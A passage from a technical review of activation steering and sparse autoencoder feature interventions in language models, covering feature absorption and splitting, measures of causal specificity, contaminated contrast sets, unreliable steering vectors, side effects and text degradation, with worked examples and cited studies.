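This loss is serious in a real model. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE, its next-token predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that errors in the residual stream are especially harmful because every later layer reads from it. If a developer left out e, the measured effect of steering would be mixed with the damage from these errors.

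Because the decoder is linear, clamping simplifies to:

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

All the other features, the bias and the error cancel out, so with ReLU or JumpReLU a developer needs only one row of the encoder and that feature's bias and threshold to compute fᵢ. TopK needs the full encoder, because whether a feature is active depends on the values of all the others.

The experimenter chooses c. Templeton and colleagues express it as a multiple of the feature's highest observed value and typically try multiples from −10 to 10. Negative values are possible even though the encoder never produces them. Interesting effects usually require a value outside the range seen in training, perhaps because a feature normally fires alongside several related ones and the intervention changes only one. At 100 times the maximum, the model typically breaks down and may repeat the same token forever.

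### Suppressing a feature only where it is active

Clamping has its clearest advantage when c is zero. The formula becomes:

x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ

On any token where the feature is inactive, fᵢ is zero and the edit leaves the activation unchanged. With a ReLU encoder, this edit is Lowet and Kurzeja's gated steering formula with a strength of −1. The decoder direction alone can't provide this selectivity. In the example, x has a dot product of 3.8 with d₃, but feature 3 is inactive because the encoder's threshold is 4. Projecting out d₃ would change the activation from (5, 1) to (2.72, −2.04), whereas setting feature 3 to zero doesn't change it.

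An SAE has such a gate for every feature, but this helps only with suppression, because clamping a feature to a high value adds the most on tokens where the feature was inactive.

Adding the reconstruction error e back also limits what suppression can remove, because any part of a concept that the SAE failed to reconstruct is in e and returns to the activation. Suppression has no effect where the concept is present but the encoder fails to activate the feature, which happens often.

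### Concepts with no feature

Some concepts have no feature in the SAE's dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Whether a concept gets its own feature depends heavily on how often it appears in the text. They roughly estimate that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary of about a billion live features.

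A model can represent a concept even if the autoencoder has no single feature for it. For example, it could represent New York City by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State. Those two features may be enough to reconstruct the activation, but a developer would have no single value to clamp, and changing either feature would also affect other places.

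### One concept split over several features

A wider dictionary includes features for rarer concepts, but it also tends to split common concepts into several features, which is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their SAE with 1 million features, two in the SAE with 4 million, and eleven in the SAE with 34 million. The extra features let the SAE fit each variety of a concept more closely without activating more features at once.

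Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with separate features for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". They detect splits by training a classifier on the most useful feature and then adding the next most useful. If F1 rises by more than 0.03, they count the second feature as part of the same concept. They don't consider splitting a serious problem for interpretation, since both features are easy to recognise. It is a bigger problem for control, because a developer who wants to control the whole concept has to find and clamp every piece. The general feature may also disappear. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a punctuation feature can split into separate features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation as a whole, which may be the concept the model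 uses.

### A general feature with holes in it

Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues examined an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with a feature that seemed to detect tokens starting with "S". It had an F1 of 0.81 and fired on most such tokens, but not on "short". A narrower feature for the word "short" fired instead. The narrower feature's decoder direction had a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the general feature's, but the narrower feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S".

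To test whether the model used the narrow feature's "starts with S" component, they removed the feature from the activation. This greatly reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter of "short". The effect disappeared when they repeated the test with that component taken out of the feature, so the narrow feature had absorbed part of the general one.

The sparsity penalty encourages this whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal" in an example from *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs. Suppose p is the direction for "starts with S" and q is the direction for everything else about "short". An SAE with separate features for p and q needs both to reconstruct the word. If the "short" feature instead writes p + q, the "starts with S" feature can switch off without making the reconstruction worse. An L0 penalty then falls by λ every time the word appears.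 An L1 penalty falls from 2λ to about 1.41λ if p and q are perpendicular and have length one.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only alongside a more general one, its decoder direction mixed the two, and the encoder for the general feature stopped firing whenever the narrower feature was present.

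They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. A developer therefore can't fix it by training a larger dictionary, the obvious remedy for missing concepts. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it requires the general feature to be completely inactive and a single narrow feature to be active in its place. *SAEBench* extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases where several features replace the general one.

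Absorption affects suppression and amplification differently. Setting "starts with S" to zero leaves "short" unchanged, because the feature was already inactive there and the narrow feature still supplies the first-letter information. Zeroing a feature affects only tokens where it is active, so it spares unrelated tokens but also misses some the developer meant to change. Amplifying "starts with S" may still work well, since in the artificial case its decoder direction remained correct and only its encoder failed on some tokens. Amplifying the narrow feature would strengthen both concepts at once.

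## What makes an intervention causally specific?

A specific intervention changes its target, does so in the same way on every input, and changes nothing else. One number can't capture all three criteria, because an intervention can do well on one by doing badly on another. For example, steering with a strength of zero has no side effects, but it doesn't change the target either.

### Effect on the target and isolation of the rest

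Two of the measurements come from Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, who call the effect on the target completeness and the isolation of everything else selectivity. They train probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from an activation, and look at how the predictions change. For an intervention that gives a property a new value, the formulas are:

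completeness = 1 − δ(P′_target, P*_target)

selectivity = 1 − δ(P′_other, P_other) / m

P and P′ are a probe's predictions before and after the intervention, and P* is the prediction a perfect intervention would produce. The distance δ is the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no property is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". Dividing by m, the largest distance possible, keeps selectivity between 0 and 1.

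Suppose an intervention is meant to change the subject of a sentence from singular to plural. If the probe afterwards gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the probability that another noun is singular falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the distance is 0.4, m is 0.8, and selectivity is 0.5. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, here about 0.64, so that an intervention can't score well by doing nothing.

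They tried this on BERT, an older language model, with sentences such as "the boy with the keys" followed by a missing verb. Every method they tested involved a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity, and none was reliable at all layers. Probes, like steering vectors, can also pick up correlated features. If the two nouns usually agree in number, a probe for one noun's number may partly rely on the other's, so they trained the probes on a subset of sentences in which the two numbers were independent.

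Probes describe what an activation contains, which may differ from what the model does with it. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measures how isolated a steered feature's effect is by counting the SAE features at a later layer that change by more than 0.05. It divides this count by the average size of the change in the model's next-token scores. Without that division, a feature that hardly affected the model would look highly isolated.

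### Consistency across inputs

An average effect can hide inputs on which the intervention does nothing or does the opposite. Duan's measure of stability compares the change in next-token scores on each input, Δᵢ, with the average change, Δ̄:

signed stability = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)

absolute stability = average of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

If steering has the same effect on two inputs and exactly the reverse effect on a third, the three cosines are 1, 1 and −1. Signed stability is 0.33 and absolute stability is 1. A developer who needs steering to make the text more polite every time should check signed stability, because absolute stability shows only that the changes lie along one line.

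### Advantage over another direction of equal size

Any large enough change to an activation will affect the output, so comparing a steered model with an unsteered one isn't enough to show that the effect is specific to the chosen direction. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the language model OLMo towards or away from social events in stories. At a strength of 16, a random direction lowered the rate of these events by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering. Compared with that random direction, the intended direction raised the rate by 23.7 points and its reverse lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, these effects are about +17 and −24 points, so the choice of baseline changes which direction appears to have the larger effect.

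*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used three controls for steering vectors computed as a difference in means over contrasting pairs. The first was a direction of the same length as the steering vector. The second was a vector computed the same way from the same data, but with the examples' labels shuffled to remove the contrast. The third and strictest was a direction that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did. Averaged over 109 steering settings, the steering vectors had a gain of 0.124 in the intended direction, while the gains for all three controls were near zero.

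A random direction may be too weak a control to show that an intervention is causally specific. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested function vectors, which are directions intended to make a model carry out a particular task. In a Llama model, the target vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, while four comparison directions of equal length ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In a Qwen model, the target vector scored 0.544, which was below three non-random comparison directions (0.612 to 0.665) but above a random direction (0.175), so a random control alone would have made the vector look specific to its task.

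The same study also found that part of the steering effect was tied to a particular label rather than to the task. When the experimenters kept the task but remapped its output labels, the unedited models followed the new mapping, but the effect of steering did not reverse with it.

### Which changes count as side effects

Making a text more formal will probably also remove contractions, which should not in itself count against the intervention. In the interventionist account, a philosophical account of causation summarised in *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally*, an ideal intervention on a variable changes no other variable at the time of the change, but the new value can then affect other variables. On this view, the loss of contractions is acceptable if it results from the more formal tone, but not if the steering vector also suppresses contractions directly.

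*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) calls two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays the same. Changing English to French is separable from changing male to female, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination, but not from changing English to Russian. It makes sense to require that an intervention on one concept leave another unchanged only if the two are separable.

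In *Causation in Biology* (2009), the philosopher James Woodward distinguishes several properties that are often all called "specific". Stability means that a causal relationship continues to hold when background conditions change, which corresponds to consistency across inputs. Specificity has two senses. One is the ideal of one cause with one effect, which corresponds to isolation. The other is what David Lewis called influence, where many different changes in the cause lead to many different changes in the effect. *What is Causal Specificity About* explains that influence allows fine-grained control. For example, a volume dial has this kind of specificity, unlike an on/off switch.

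Unlike the other measurements, influence captures whether a developer can choose the size of the effect. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) come close to measuring this in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They try several steering strengths, fit a line to the model's preference for the target answer, and use the slope to measure steerability. But a sudden jump from one answer to the other also gives a positive slope, so one needs to look at the individual points as well.

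### What each kind of experiment can establish

Zou and colleagues separate four kinds of evidence about a direction. Correlation means the direction predicts the concept on familiar data, and preferably on unfamiliar data too. Manipulation means that strengthening or weakening the direction changes behaviour compared with a baseline, which is evidence of causation. To test necessity, an experimenter removes the direction and measures how much worse the model does. To test sufficiency, the experimenter removes the concept completely, restores only the identified activity, and measures how much performance returns. Most of Zou and colleagues' own experiments tested correlation or manipulation.

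Necessity and sufficiency matter for different uses. Suppressing a concept works only if the direction is necessary, because otherwise the model can still express the concept by another route. Absorption causes this problem in SAEs. For example, a feature for the word "short" can absorb the information that the word starts with S, so removing the "starts with S" feature leaves that information in place. Adding a concept requires something closer to sufficiency, and other routes don't matter much.

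None of these experiments requires anything outside the target to stay the same. A direction that mixes formal tone with legal vocabulary could predict formality, increase it when added, reduce it when removed and restore it when put back. It could pass all four tests even if adding it also put legal terms such as "hereinafter" into ordinary letters.

### Why a push spreads

Let φⱼ(h) be any quantity that the later layers compute from the activation h, such as the score of a token or the value of a later feature. If φⱼ is smooth near h, then adding αv gives:

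φⱼ(h + αv) = φⱼ(h) + α∇φⱼ(h)·v + (α²/2) vᵀHⱼv + …

The gradient ∇φⱼ(h) is a vector that records how fast φⱼ changes as each coordinate of h increases. Hⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the gradient itself changes. When α is small, the terms with α² and higher powers are much smaller than the one before them, which leaves:

change in φⱼ ≈ α∇φⱼ(h)·v

So the side effect on φⱼ depends on how much the steering vector overlaps with the direction φⱼ is sensitive to. Duan derives the same approximation for later SAE features, but only to motivate his choice of predictors.

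Under this approximation, reducing α does not make steering more specific, because it shrinks the target effect and the side effect in the same proportion. Reversing the direction should also reverse the side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for weak steering, which improved some off-target scores. Those gains disappeared or reversed when the direction was reversed.

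The gradient also depends on h, so a fixed vector can have different side effects on different inputs. The approximation fails for strong pushes. Doubling α quadruples the α² term, which keeps its sign when the direction reverses. A later feature well below its activation threshold has a gradient of zero, so the formula predicts no change in it, but a large enough push can still switch it on.

### Two concepts that overlap

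Suppose an activation has two numbers, formal tone has the direction u₁ = (1, 0), and legal vocabulary has the direction u₂ = (0.6, 0.8). A developer who wants more formal text collects formal and casual examples, but many of the formal ones are contracts. On average, the formal examples have 2 more units of tone and 1 more unit of legal vocabulary. The difference in means is:

v = 2u₁ + u₂ = (2, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

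The vector has a legal-vocabulary component because the two sides of the example set differ in legal vocabulary. If the developer matches the sides on legal vocabulary, the difference becomes 2u₁ = (2, 0). One way to do this is to write a casual version of each contract that keeps its legal terms. An SAE feature whose decoder direction is exactly u₁ gives the same direction, but matching removes the unwanted component without a dictionary.

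The effect on the model still depends on how later layers read the two concepts. In the first case, they read tone with the vector b₁ = (1, −0.75) and legal vocabulary with b₂ = (0, 1.25). These vectors separate the concepts perfectly because b₁ gives 1 for u₁ and 0 for u₂, and b₂ gives 0 for u₁ and 1 for u₂. In the second case, later layers read each concept along its own direction, u₁ or u₂. The table shows how much each steering vector, applied with a strength of 1, changes the readings in the two cases.

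| Steering vector | Tone, read with b₁ | Legal vocabulary, read with b₂ | Tone, read along u₁ | Legal vocabulary, read along u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched examples, (2.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Matched examples, (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| SAE feature, (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

When the readings separate the concepts, matching the examples or using the SAE feature removes the side effect completely. When later layers read along u₁ and u₂, the unmatched vector adds about 0.85 units of legal vocabulary for each unit of tone. The matched vector and the SAE feature still add 0.6, because what the intervention writes overlaps with what later layers read. Leakage therefore comes from both the contrast set and the geometry, and a perfect dictionary removes only the leakage from the contrast set.

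### Detecting a contaminated contrast set

Bhattarai and Alhanai looked for a statistic that predicts whether a steering vector will work. The best one they found is a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the difference in means divided by the total variance within the two groups of examples. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 across six models and 38 datasets. In artificial activations with a known true direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched that direction, and almost no correlation with the largest overlap between features.

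This suggests that recovering the right direction matters more for steerability than how crowded the space is. But steerability measures only the effect on the target, and in the artificial data the other features were random noise that did not differ systematically between the two sides. The ratio could be misleading when those features do differ. In the tone example, the squared length of the difference in means is 7.4 without matching and 4 with it. If the variance within each group is the same in both cases, the unmatched, contaminated contrast set gets the better score.

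### Reading and writing directions

In the example, a steering vector can avoid the geometric leak even when later layers read along u₁ and u₂. The vector (1, −0.75) raises the tone reading by 1 and changes the legal reading by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. It equals about 1.56u₁ − 0.94u₂, so it adds tone and subtracts enough legal vocabulary to cancel the leak. It isn't the direction of either concept, and there is no particular reason to expect an SAE to learn it, since SAE training rewards reconstructing activations, not isolating effects.

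Park and colleagues prove a general version of this for the model's last step, where next-token scores are linear in the activation. A steering direction for one concept must have a positive dot product with the vector used to read out that concept, and a dot product of zero with the vectors used to read out all concepts separable from it. Adding any amount of such a direction then changes the probability of the target concept without changing the probabilities of the separable concepts.

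They also show that the angle between two concept directions can be misleading. Stretching and skewing the space of activations, then adjusting the vectors that read from it to compensate, leaves the output probabilities exactly the same. This changes the angles between steering directions but not their dot products with the reading vectors. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the ideal case in which perpendicular concept directions prevent interference. That case requires a measure of angle under which separable concepts are perpendicular, and the ordinary dot product may not provide one.

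*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes the same distinction between writing and reading for features in general. A feature's writing direction must be nearly perpendicular to the reading directions of other features, but not to their writing directions. The paper constructs a case in which all the writing directions point nearly the same way and a linear readout can still recover every feature. An SAE's encoder also supplies reading directions, but the model's later layers may read the same concept differently.

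Perfect isolation is usually impossible when a model represents many concepts in a limited number of dimensions. In a 4,000-dimensional space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to 4,000 independent reading directions. If a model reads more concepts than it has dimensions, a developer generally has to choose which overlaps to remove and accept small ones elsewhere.

Another construction by Garg and colleagues shows roughly how far a strong push can raise interference above its normal level. It assumes that at most k features are active at once, each with a value no greater than 1, and keeps total interference below a tolerance ε by making every overlap smaller than ε/k. If a developer sets a feature to α, that feature alone can contribute up to αε/k. With k = 50, a value of 10 could add up to a fifth of the tolerance, and a value of 100 could add up to twice the tolerance.

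## When does representation control change more than intended?

The contract-heavy vector for formal tone was hypothetical, but researchers have found the same fault in real models, and some have produced it on purpose. Carefully balancing the contrast set solves only part of the problem. The resulting vector can still shift the model's behaviour in the wrong direction on many inputs, or change behaviour that has no obvious connection to its target. At high strengths, it also degrades the generated text.

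### Vectors that pick up the topic

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) used two versions of the data for each of ten concepts. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other was deliberately skewed so that about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. The steered text was scored from 0 to 2 on a combination of whether the concept was present, instruction-following and fluency. A steering vector computed from averages scored 0.565 with mixed topics and 0.306 with skewed ones. On the skewed data, its cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849, so about 72% of its squared length lay along that direction. Projecting out the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, but this requires knowing which unwanted property to remove.

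Their own method needs no topic labels. It uses examples of several other concepts, and scores each direction w by how much more the target's activations spread along it than the others' do:

score(w) = wᵀS_target w − r wᵀS_others w

Here wᵀSw is the average squared component along w, measured from a common centre, and r is a weight. With r = 1, a direction whose averages are 9 for the target and 1 for the other concepts scores 9 − 1 = 8, while a topic direction with averages of 4 and 16 scores 4 − 16 = −12. The method projects the steering vector onto a small set of high-scoring directions, which removes most of the topic. On the skewed data, the projected vector scored 0.543, or 88% of its score on the mixed data.

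An unintended property that only the target examples have would probably pass this filter. If every formal example is a contract and no other group contains contracts, legal language also gets a high score. Matched pairs can handle that case, but only if someone has thought of the property beforehand.

### Vectors that pick up the answer

The answer label can also contaminate a steering vector. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct problems about whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model always answered "entailment", even when the first statement was "Alice is married to Bob" and the second was "Alice is married to Alice". They computed a vector by subtracting the average activation on failures from the average on successes. On the contradiction problems, success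 almost always meant answering "contradiction" and failure meant answering "entailment", so the vector mostly encoded the label.

Steering only on problems whose correct answer was "contradiction" raised accuracy to 100%. On another set of problems, steering lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model began to call valid inferences contradictions. On three other reasoning tests, the vector behaved just like a constant added to the label's score. A vector from principal component analysis had the same fault and lowered accuracy to 44.2%.

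A check on unrelated tasks would have missed this, because "contradiction" isn't a possible answer to a trivia question. Yuan and Vlachos propose balancing the labels on the two sides of the contrast set, or projecting out the directions the model uses to score the label words. Balancing should keep the label out of the vector, but an earlier experiment shows that the answer format can still affect how well steering works.

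### Inputs that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested difference-in-means vectors on 40 multiple-choice datasets, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They randomised whether option A or option B showed the target behaviour. For each question, they applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the difference between the two answers' scores. On several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, which means that steering towards the behaviour made it less likely.

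The answer format explained part of the variation. Steering worked better on some datasets when the behaviour was option A and on others when it was option B, although both orders were equally common in the contrast set. So the random ordering that Wehner and colleagues recommend doesn't guarantee that steering will work equally well in both.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 datasets. They computed each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500. On about a third of the test questions, steering shifted the model's response in the opposite direction from the one intended. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

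A comparison of seven prompt types, meant to test whether better prompts would help, found that none clearly beat the others. The prompts differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself, and all had a positive effect on average. This result comes from multiple-choice questions and may not carry over to generated text, where Ye and colleagues later found large differences between sources of activations.

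Adding examples makes the vector more stable. Braun and colleagues got very different vectors from different random samples of 5 to 30 examples, but almost identical ones, with cosine similarities above 0.99, from samples of 200 to 500. So a noisy estimate of the average can't explain the reversed effects they found with 250 examples. For some behaviours, the average difference is a poor summary of the individual differences.

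Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on datasets whose contrast-pair differences aligned more closely with their average. For example, if two contrast pairs give the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1), their average is (4, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with it. The differences (1, 4) and (1, −4) average to (1, 0), but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.24 with that average.

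Separation between the two sides was also a good predictor. They projected the activations onto the line through the two averages and calculated:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the projected values on each side, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. With averages of 1 and −1, d′ is 4 if both standard deviations are 0.5, and 1 if both are 2. A developer can calculate d′ and the agreement from the contrast set before steering anything, so they provide warnings that take little computation.

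Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, suggests that agreement may be low because the model represents some behaviours in a non-linear way that no single direction can approximate well. Tan and colleagues also raise this possibility, but add that a dataset may combine several behaviours that the model represents separately. Splitting the dataset might fix the second problem, but the first would require a different kind of intervention.

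Choosing a better layer has limited benefit. Tan and colleagues tried every layer and found that the best one was nearly the same across datasets (layer 13 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen). According to *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024), many behaviours could not be steered at any layer or strength.

Steering vectors that worked on the original prompts usually also worked with new instructions. The rank correlation between how well they worked in the two settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But the vectors tended to transfer less well when the new instructions changed the unsteered model's behaviour. This is a drawback because people often steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

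### Several vectors for one behaviour

The seven prompt types performed alike, yet their vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can't determine a unique vector. The earlier approximation for small pushes gives a change of αJv in the next-token scores, where each row of J is the gradient of one score. If Jn = 0 for some other vector n, then:

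J(v + n) = Jv

The vectors v and v + n therefore have the same effect, so no test of the output can show which one is the model's direction for politeness. This is strictly true only if n has no effect on any prompt, which is hard to satisfy because J changes from prompt to prompt.

In tests on five traits in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, adding a random perpendicular vector to v changed the trait scores by only 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations on average. Difference-in-means and principal-component vectors had cosine similarities ranging from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

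These numbers compare one steered model with another, so they would also be small if neither vector did much. This may be true of the sentiment vectors in Llama, which had similar effects despite a cosine similarity of −0.54. The random vectors may also have been too small to have much effect, because they had length one while v kept its original length. The proof is more convincing than the experiments, but it covers only small perturbations.

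A component with no effect on the output is harmless at low strengths. The practical risk is that two vectors can have the same effect on the target behaviour but different effects elsewhere. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in Llama-3.1-8B. Two vectors, one from principal component analysis and the other from a difference in means, both steered the model to make fewer unsupported claims. But the first also reduced the number of answers that conflicted with a supplied text, while the second increased it. A developer who tests only the target behaviour would have no reason to prefer the first vector.

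### Side effects on other behaviour

Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered each model towards one goal, such as less hallucination or less bias, and measured the effects on the rest of a collection of 18 datasets. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 percentage points on average, so checking them alone would have missed nearly all the side effects. Social behaviours, which include sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user) and favouring particular brands, were the most vulnerable, with a 76% decline in the worst case. Steering against hallucination also shifted political views, by as much as 28% to the left or 25% to the right depending on the model. Steering against bias changed how often Gemma and Qwen hallucinated.

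In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) mapped side effects more systematically. They defined 67 behaviours and computed a difference-in-means vector for each. Between 47 and 52 of these vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they generated about 128,000 responses at steering strengths low enough to keep the text intact. Another language model then rated every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

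Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007. Ong and colleagues also cite several studies in which steering for other purposes accidentally weakened a model's refusals.

Some of these changes are not faults in the vectors, since a more thorough answer will naturally be less concise. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the effects. But response length explained at most 19% of the links between behaviours, and about half of the significant links changed little after the researchers removed this pattern.

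Steering one behaviour often affects a second differently from how steering the second affects the first. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. This can happen when the directions that steering writes differ from the directions that later layers read. Suppose steering A adds (1, 0) and steering B adds (0, 1), while later layers read A with (1, −0.5) and B with (0.5, 1). Steering A then raises the reading of B by 0.5, and steering B lowers the reading of A by 0.5, even though the two steering vectors are perpendicular.

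Comparing steering vectors is a poor safety check. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best alternative measure explained 23%. Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by using unsteered text to learn how a change at one layer spreads to later ones. Their method correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the major side effects it flagged, which is useful for deciding what to test but leaves many errors.

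### Does projection cause fewer side effects than addition?

Projection removes only as much of a concept as the activation contains, so it should disturb the activation less than subtracting a fixed vector. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) provides some support for this in experiments that changed the tense of a sentence. Subtracting a fixed vector for the old tense reduced steering performance by 4% in Llama-8B and 12.5% in Qwen-7B. It also made the steering less selective, while projecting out the old tense made it more selective.

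The evidence from Siu and colleagues is mixed. They measure effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, and entanglement as the root mean square of the changes on everything else:

effectiveness = (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over the other datasets)

Here y and y′ are the scores before and after steering. If steering raises the target score from 0.80 to 0.85, its effectiveness is 0.25. If two other scores change by 0.03 and −0.04, the entanglement is about 0.035, and the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement is about 7. Entanglement also counts unintended improvements as side effects.

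The table shows this ratio for two methods that use a difference in means. Higher is better, and a negative value means steering made the target worse.

| Goal and method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less bias, projection | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| Less bias, addition | −0.41 | 4.26 | −0.05 |
| Less hallucination, projection | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Less hallucination, addition | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 |

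Projection did better on bias in every model, but addition did better on hallucination in two of the three. The two methods also used different prompts, and projection acted at every layer while addition acted at one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the operator's effect. Even the high ratios for bias reflect small gains, since no method achieved more than 20% of the possible improvement.

Gated steering, which acts only on prompts that meet a condition, often reduced entanglement but worked poorly for bias because too many prompts met the condition.

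### Why strong steering damages the text

The same value of α can be a small push in one model and a large one in another. In the tense experiments, Llama-8B needed lower strengths than Qwen-7B, whose activations are generally longer. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steered models from English to Chinese, therefore measures the push relative to the original activation:

ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

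Many effective settings had a modest ρ, while larger values more often went with unstable or degenerate text.

A large ρ is harmful partly because of normalisation. Before each attention part and each MLP, a typical transformer rescales the activation to a standard size. If v is perpendicular to h, rescaling h + αv to the original length multiplies the h part by:

1 / √(1 + ρ²)

This factor is 0.89 when ρ is 0.5, 0.71 when ρ is 1, and 0.20 when ρ is 5. The push therefore weakens everything else in the activation, including information about the user's question, the instructions and the unfinished sentence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that when steering covers every token, the next-token scores approach values that depend only on v, and not on the prompt, as α grows.

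Steering can make a model's answers less relevant and less coherent than prompting does. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance to the topic, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two ways of prompting the model. They scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompting. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* cites work by Stickland and colleagues in which steering, in some cases, reduced the quality of answers to complex questions as much as halving the model's pretraining compute would.

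Weak steering has a cost too, but a smaller one. In their simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that for small α:

increase in loss ≈ (α²/2) × average variance of v's effect on the token scores

The loss is the average next-token prediction error on the training text. It has no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model has the lowest possible loss, so a small push in either direction can only raise it. Measurements on a million tokens of web text showed the same U-shaped curve around zero in every model tested.

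Halving a small α therefore cuts this general damage to about a quarter, while the effect on the target falls only by about half. Specific side effects shrink only as fast as the target effect. Ong and colleagues found that these side effects grew roughly in proportion to strength, as the approximation for small pushes predicts.

Some methods try to limit the damage at a given strength. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) rescales the steered activation to its original length and limits its component along v, and reports a consistent and sizeable benefit. Rescaling leaves the activation's direction unchanged, so it can't restore the prompt's share of the activation, but it stops an unusually long activation from outweighing what later layers add.

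Other methods choose the strength more carefully. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest α that doesn't cause obvious degeneration, then searching below it for the value that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping the increase in loss under a set limit. Siu and colleagues use a similar filter, which rejects any combination of layer and strength that changes next-token predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without the filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Even with it, social behaviours and moral and political judgments changed by more than 10 percentage points on average in Llama-3.1-8B, so specific behaviours can change substantially even when general damage is limited.

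## Do sparse features do what their labels say, and only that?

A feature that recognises a concept well can still be poor at producing it. In 2025, Arad and colleagues gave features an input score for how well they capture patterns in the model's input, and an output score for their effect on its output. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports that features rarely score high on both. A developer who chooses a feature by its label may therefore pick one that detects well but steers badly, like the feature described earlier that fired on business competition but promoted words about war.

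### Do interpretable dictionaries steer better?

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* trained 90 SAEs on three models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. Its interpretability score measured how well a language model's labels predicted which new passages would activate each feature. To score steering, it turned up 100 features from each SAE while the model followed ten instructions. A language model rated the results from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction-following and fluency combined.

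The researchers then compared the SAEs two at a time, using Kendall's τ. Without ties, this is:

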